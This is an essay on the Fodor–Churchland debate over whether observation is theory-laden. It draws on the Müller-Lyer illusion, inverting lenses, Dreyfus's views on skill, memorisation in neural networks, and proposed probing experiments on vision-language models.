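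The main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in fins that fold back along the line, like a double-headed arrow, and the other ends in fins that spread outwards. The second line looks longer. In the textbook explanation, the visual system treats the lines as corners in three dimensions and infers that the second is further away. A more distant line must be longer to take up the same space in the image. The illusion therefore depends on background knowledge about how solid objects appear in a flat image. Yet people who have measured the lines and know why the illusion occurs still see the second as longer.

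Fodor proposes that perceptual systems are encapsulated, meaning they draw inferences from a limited store of information and cannot use the rest of what the person believes. For instance, the system that works out the grammar of a spoken sentence needs information about which words are nouns, but not about how unlikely a line about Pooh and Piglet is in a philosophy lecture. If it relied on such expectations, listeners would struggle to understand the line when a lecturer did say it. Similarly, an animal that saw only what it expected would be slow to notice an unexpected predator.

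On this account, how things look is separate from what a person concludes. Perceptual systems produce a hypothesis about what is there, and the person checks it against everything else they know. Someone familiar with the illusion still sees the lines as unequal but believes they are equal. Observations can be wrong, but they are wrong in the same way for people with different theories, so those people can still agree on what an experiment showed.

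### Churchland's objections

Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replies that encapsulation would not make observation neutral, because assumptions that everyone shares and nobody can revise may still be false. Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, answers that these assumptions concern things like how three-dimensional objects project onto the retina, and that hardly any scientific dispute depends on them.

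Churchland also denies that perception is encapsulated. People can make an ambiguous drawing switch between a duck and a rabbit, and they can do something similar with a folded card that has one half in slight shadow. At first both halves seem to be the same colour, but if the viewer closes one eye and imagines the fold pointing the other way, the card seems to change shape and the shadow looks like a difference in colour. Fodor replies that people cause these switches by moving their eyes, or simply by waiting, and that changing their beliefs has no such effect. Similarly, people can raise their heart rate by touching their toes a hundred times, which doesn't mean that beliefs control the heart directly.

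Inverting lenses are harder to explain away. They turn the visual world upside down, but after about a week of normal activity, wearers say it no longer looks inverted. When they take the lenses off, they are briefly disoriented again. Practice produced this change, since knowing how the lenses worked had not been enough. Fodor points out that growing bodies must constantly readjust hand-eye coordination, so there is probably a special mechanism for it. Experiments by Held and Bossom support this, because subjects adapted little when the experimenters moved them around passively. To show that theories can reshape perception, Churchland would need a case that doesn't involve such a mechanism, like someone whose visual field changed because they learned physics.

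The Müller-Lyer illusion may itself be learned. Churchland notes that the textbook explanation attributes it to long experience of judging size and distance, so people who grew up in a very different environment might not have it. Psychologists who compared cultures similarly proposed that rectangular rooms and right angles train the visual system to produce the illusion, as Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* explains. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, challenge this idea and argue that culture has only a limited effect on how people see. How this dispute is resolved matters more to Churchland than to Fodor, because the illusion persists despite contrary beliefs whether it is learned or innate.

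Edward (2011), in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions*, makes a different objection, that knowing about the illusion might affect how the lines look without making the illusion go away. This remains only a possibility until someone identifies the other effect.

Part of the disagreement is about where perception ends. Churchland imagines a community that grows up believing heat is a fluid called caloric. When its members touch a hot kettle, they report high caloric pressure as immediately as other people report heat. Churchland takes this to show that even spontaneous observations depend on theory. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it will feel different to each hand, whatever the person believes about heat. Fodor concludes that a theory can change how people describe such an experience without changing the experience.

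### Slow training and current beliefs

Two questions run through this debate, and a simple formula helps to separate them. Write a percept, meaning how something looks to a person, as

$$p = F_K(x, B)$$

where $x$ is the sensory input, $K$ is the information built into the perceptual system and $B$ is what the person currently believes. In Fodor's terms, perception is synchronically penetrable if changing $B$ changes $p$ while $x$ and $K$ stay the same. It is diachronically penetrable if experience can change $K$. The Müller-Lyer illusion is evidence about the first, and inverting lenses are evidence about the second.

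Fodor accepts that experience changes $K$ to some extent, because children learn the grammar of their language from what they hear. Churchland accepts that a new belief seldom changes perception by itself. Most physics students memorise Newton's laws without coming to see motion differently, and the few who do see it differently have practised applying the laws. The two philosophers therefore disagree less about the effect of a single belief than their tone suggests. They dispute how far training can reshape perception, which Fodor calls an open empirical question. He adds that perception needn't resist all training for science to work, as long as people with different training can still agree on where a dial is pointing.

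DesAutels (1995), in *Two Types of Theories*, argues that Churchland's claims lose their significance for the theory of knowledge because they blur the distinction between high-level, cognitive theories and low-level, embodied ones. People can revise high-level theories directly, but they change low-level theories through training. The weights of a neural network are like low-level theories in this respect, since training changes them but a user's arguments in a chatbot conversation do not.

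Raftopoulos (2001), in *Is perception informationally encapsulated?*, agrees with Churchland that observation as a whole involves top-down processes, but argues that an earlier stage remains encapsulated despite perceptual learning. A companion paper, *Reentrant neural pathways and the theory-ladenness of perception* (2001), responds to Churchland's argument that the brain has many pathways from higher areas back to lower ones. It argues that these pathways let early visual areas take part in later tasks, and that knowledge about specific objects does not affect early vision. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Raftopoulos's later book, *Cognition and Perception*, compares this position to that of the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that only early vision is encapsulated. Feedback between visual areas, as in illusory contours, contradicts this claim only if it carries the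 person's beliefs.

Beliefs might still shape perception slowly, by guiding what people learn to see. The learner would have to hold the belief before their perception changed, and its content would have to specify what changes. Beliefs often play a much smaller role than this. In an experiment by Sowden, Davies and Roling, beginners learned that abnormalities in X-ray images show up as dots. Practice made them better at seeing faint dots, but those who practised on bright dots did not improve on dark ones, and vice versa. Both groups had the same belief about dots, so the difference must have come from the images they practised on.

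In another experiment, Goldstone taught people to distinguish the brightness of coloured squares from their saturation by having them sort examples and telling them whether they were right. Telling them to look at the saturation would have helped little at first, because they couldn't yet see it separately. In cases like these, a belief directs people to the right examples, and practice with those examples teaches them to see the difference.

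### Past experience without stored memories

In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) asks how past experience affects present perception. One of his examples, which draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, is learning to drive. A beginner follows a rule, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour, whereas an expert leaving a motorway feels that the car is going too fast and slows down without consulting any rule. The expert's past learning affects how the situation appears, and no separate memory has to be added to it.

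Dreyfus contrasts this with the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea that the front of an object reminds people of similar objects, and that these memories tell them what to expect at the back. But anything resembles anything else in countless ways, so to call up the right memories, people would already have to know what they were looking at.

Feedforward networks avoid this difficulty. Training changes their connections, so later inputs produce outputs that reflect past examples. Dreyfus says that the network doesn't have to search for a similar example and could not retrieve one. The reading network's success with made-up words shows that he is right about the first point.

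But something like association may still happen inside the network. In the Hebbian model of an MLP layer, an input retrieves the stored values whose keys it resembles. The objection to Husserl doesn't apply here because training determines which similarities count. Neural networks may therefore show how an associationist explanation could work, whereas Dreyfus thinks they allow philosophers to give up on such explanations. He may still be right about particular past events, however, because the keys and values don't have to correspond to them.

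Dreyfus also doubts that a network without a body could learn the similarities that people see, because bodies affect which things people encounter early and often, and what they count as success. Networks trained on photographs have done better than he expected. VGG16, for example, separates related objects from unrelated ones much as people do. But its success is not a clean test of whether a network needs a body, because people took the photographs and chose the labels.

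### Hidden nodes before the input arrives

Dreyfus also suggests that the initial state of a network's hidden nodes might correspond to the expectations and perspective that an expert brings to a situation. In more sophisticated networks that better model the brain, he writes, the hidden nodes are already active from earlier inputs when a new input arrives, so the output depends on both the new input and this initial state.

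The comparison appears in a discussion of feedforward networks, but it does not apply to a strictly feedforward network, whose activations depend only on the current input and the weights. A recurrent network also carries over activity from earlier inputs. Suppose a unit that triggers braking becomes active when its total input exceeds 1, and the sight of a curve contributes 0.7. The curve alone never activates the unit in a feedforward network, but in a recurrent network, activity left over from rain a minute earlier might add 0.5, bringing the total to 1.2 and triggering braking.

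The closest equivalent to an expert's expectations in a feedforward network is a prior stored in a unit's bias. But an expert's expectations change with the situation, such as whether the day is wet or dry, while the bias stays the same. The expectations therefore fit a recurrent network much better.

Transformers are an intermediate case. When a language model processes a conversation, the software usually saves the activations for earlier words so the model doesn't have to recompute them. These activations are already in place when the next word arrives and affect how the model processes it, much as Dreyfus describes. However, the model could compute the same activations from the full text in one pass, so the text and the weights fully determine them.

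### Memorised training data

Networks can retrieve specific memories, despite the claim that they cannot. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on how much networks store about individual training examples. One result is that a network can learn a whole training set with random labels. Because no rule connects the inputs to these labels, the network has to store something about each example.

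To measure this for a single example with input $x$ and label $y$, researchers compare networks trained with and without it:

$$\text{memorisation} = P[f_{\text{with}}(x) = y] - P[f_{\text{without}}(x) = y]$$

Suppose networks label an odd-looking photograph of a cat correctly 95 per cent of the time if it was in their training data and 15 per cent of the time if it was not. The score is the difference, 0.80, so the networks trained on the photograph must have memorised it. For a typical photograph of a cat, the two figures might be 99 and 98 per cent. The score would then be 0.01, which means that networks can learn to label the photograph correctly from other photographs of cats.

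Language models can reproduce the training text itself, which is much closer to remembering an example than labelling a photograph is. According to Wei and colleagues, Carlini and others found that models may unintentionally memorise sensitive details such as social security numbers. Carlini and others call a string "$k$-eidetic memorised" if it appears in at most $k$ training examples and is the model's most likely continuation of some opening text. A string with a large $k$ may be common knowledge, such as a city's postcode, while one with a $k$ of 1 may be a private phone number from a single document.

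A defender of Dreyfus could reply that reproducing a text is different from remembering it. The user has to supply a suitable opening, and the model then predicts one token at a time. Nothing in the output indicates where the text came from. People can also finish a nursery rhyme without recalling when they learned it. The model doesn't look up a separate copy either, since the same weights produce both memorised and new sentences. This reply supports the claim that past experience can have an effect without a store of past episodes, but not the claim that specific examples can't be retrieved.

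Wei and colleagues describe research by Feldman and others in which memorising rare and unusual examples improved a network's accuracy on new, similarly rare cases. A network's general skill may therefore depend partly on specific examples it has stored, which would make the contrast between memories and skills less sharp than Dreyfus suggests.

### Representation or disposition?

Dreyfus thought that a skilled person's knowledge consists of dispositions to respond to situations, not representations in the mind. A language model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" clearly also has a disposition to respond that way, but it is less clear whether its weights represent the fact.

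There are good reasons to think that intermediate layers represent knowledge. Researchers can decode information from a layer with a probe, change a fact by editing a weight matrix, and use patching to show that an activation affects the answer. If "knowledge" were only a convenient description of the model's behavior, it would be surprising that editing a specific matrix could change a specific piece of knowledge.

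However, some things that nobody regards as representations would pass similar tests. Dreyfus compares skilled action to a river, which finds its way downhill without representing the lowest point. A geologist could decode past floods from the shape of the riverbed, and an engineer could edit the river's course by digging a new channel. Past floods shaped the riverbed, and it guides the water, but the river doesn't use it as a record. A sceptic can likewise say that the weights dispose the model to answer "Dublin", and that only the researcher describes this disposition as a fact about Ireland.

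Shea, in *Distinguishing Top-Down From Bottom-Up Effects*, offers a more useful test, on which information is explicit if later processes can use it. For example, a visual system might find the edges of objects from changes in contrast. Once it has located an edge, that location is explicit, because the systems for recognising objects and for reaching towards them can both use it. The assumption that changes in contrast usually mark edges is implicit, because it affects later processing only through the edges the system finds. Shea applies this test to neural networks and concludes that the weights hold information implicitly, while the activations hold it explicitly.

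By this test, the link between Ireland and Dublin is implicit until a prompt mentions Ireland. The model then computes activations that later layers can use and that can affect the answer even when researchers copy them into another run. The model cannot use its weights in this way, because it can only pass inputs through them. This may help explain why a ROME edit works in only one direction. The edit changes how the model responds to a particular subject, without giving it a statement it can use in both directions.

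Dreyfus allows that a brain state could be a representation in a "very weak sense" if it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. A network's weights easily meet this standard. Whether to call them representations is mostly a matter of definition, but experiments can test whether a piece of information is implicit or explicit.

### Learned context without beliefs

The same distinction helps to settle how the experiments on learned context bear on Fodor's and Churchland's views. Shea counts an influence on perception as top-down only if it comes from an explicit representation and reaches the perceptual process less directly than the current input does. Perceptual learning need not involve any such influence. For example, people who practise telling vertical striped patterns apart do not get better at telling horizontal ones apart, which suggests that the practice changed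 an early stage of vision.

An image classifier's only explicit representations are those it computes from the current image. If its late layers represent polar bears and ice similarly, the similarity comes from implicit knowledge in its weights, so the effect is bottom-up.

These experiments still give Churchland some support. Retrained networks learned arbitrary pairings of objects and scenes, which shows how plastic a perceptual system can be. Fodor expects visual systems to draw on much more limited information, such as the geometry of projection. If human vision learns as these networks do, $K$ contains far more than he supposed. The brain studies of co-occurrence don't settle whether human vision learns this way.

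But no experiment on these classifiers could show that current beliefs alter early vision, because the classifiers have no $B$ that an experimenter could change while holding the weights and image fixed.

Vision-language models come closer, since a prompt can tell them something new about the world. In many of them, though, the vision network processes the image without access to the text, so its designers have in effect encapsulated it. When stored knowledge contradicts the image, the conflict occurs mostly in the second half of the language model. This resembles Fodor's second stage, where people weigh how things look against what they know. But engineers chose this arrangement, so it is not evidence that the brain works the same way.

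### Experiments that could separate belief from training

Churchland cites trained musicians, who hear structure in a piece that other listeners miss. Fodor replies that Churchland must prove three things: that the training changes perception and not just knowledge about music, that the change comes from learning music theory and not just from hours of listening, and that learning acoustics instead would change perception differently.

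These conditions suggest an experiment in which three groups listen to the same recordings for the same number of hours. One group only listens, the second also studies music theory, and the third also studies acoustics. Before and after, everyone tries to detect small differences between sounds without having to name them.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People name sounds better but detect no more differences | They learned to describe what they already heard |
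| All groups improve equally | Listening changed their perception, and theory added nothing |
| Both theory groups improve more, but on the same differences | The lessons helped in a general way, perhaps by keeping people attentive |
| Each theory group improves most on the differences its own theory describes | The content of the theory affected what they learned to hear |

Liu and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and DINO resembles a partial test of Fodor's second condition for networks, since both models learned from the same images but only CLIP had captions. Training two more copies of CLIP on those images, each with a different set of captions, would address the third condition.

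Even the last result in the table would concern slow training, so a test of current beliefs has to keep the person's training fixed as well. Shea cites the philosopher Susanna Siegel's definition, on which beliefs penetrate vision if they can change what people see even when those people look at and attend to the same thing under the same conditions. An experimenter could therefore show people the same ambiguous image, control where they look and attend, and change only what they believe about it. If the belief changed the earliest responses in visual cortex, that would count against Raftopoulos's claim about early vision. A change that appeared only later could come from processing after recognition.

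In a vision-language model, the experimenter can keep the weights and the image the same and change only a sentence in the prompt. Suppose the image shows a purple strawberry. The sentence could say that the strawberries in this garden are blue, that they are red, or that the gate is blue. In models where each position can draw only on earlier ones, the sentence can affect the activations at the image positions only if it comes before the image.

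The experimenter then applies a colour probe, trained on other images without any such sentences, to the patches that show the strawberry. If the statement changes how the model represents the strawberry, the probe's reading should shift towards blue with the first prompt and towards red with the second. The third prompt should have little effect, unless the word "blue" alone shifts the reading. To test whether the model uses the shifted activations, the experimenter could patch them into a run without any statement.

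A test of early vision would also need a model with connections from the text to its first visual layers, which many current models lack. A positive result would show that stated information can alter early visual processing when such connections exist. The brain has pathways that could serve the same function, but only experiments on people can show whether those pathways carry beliefs.
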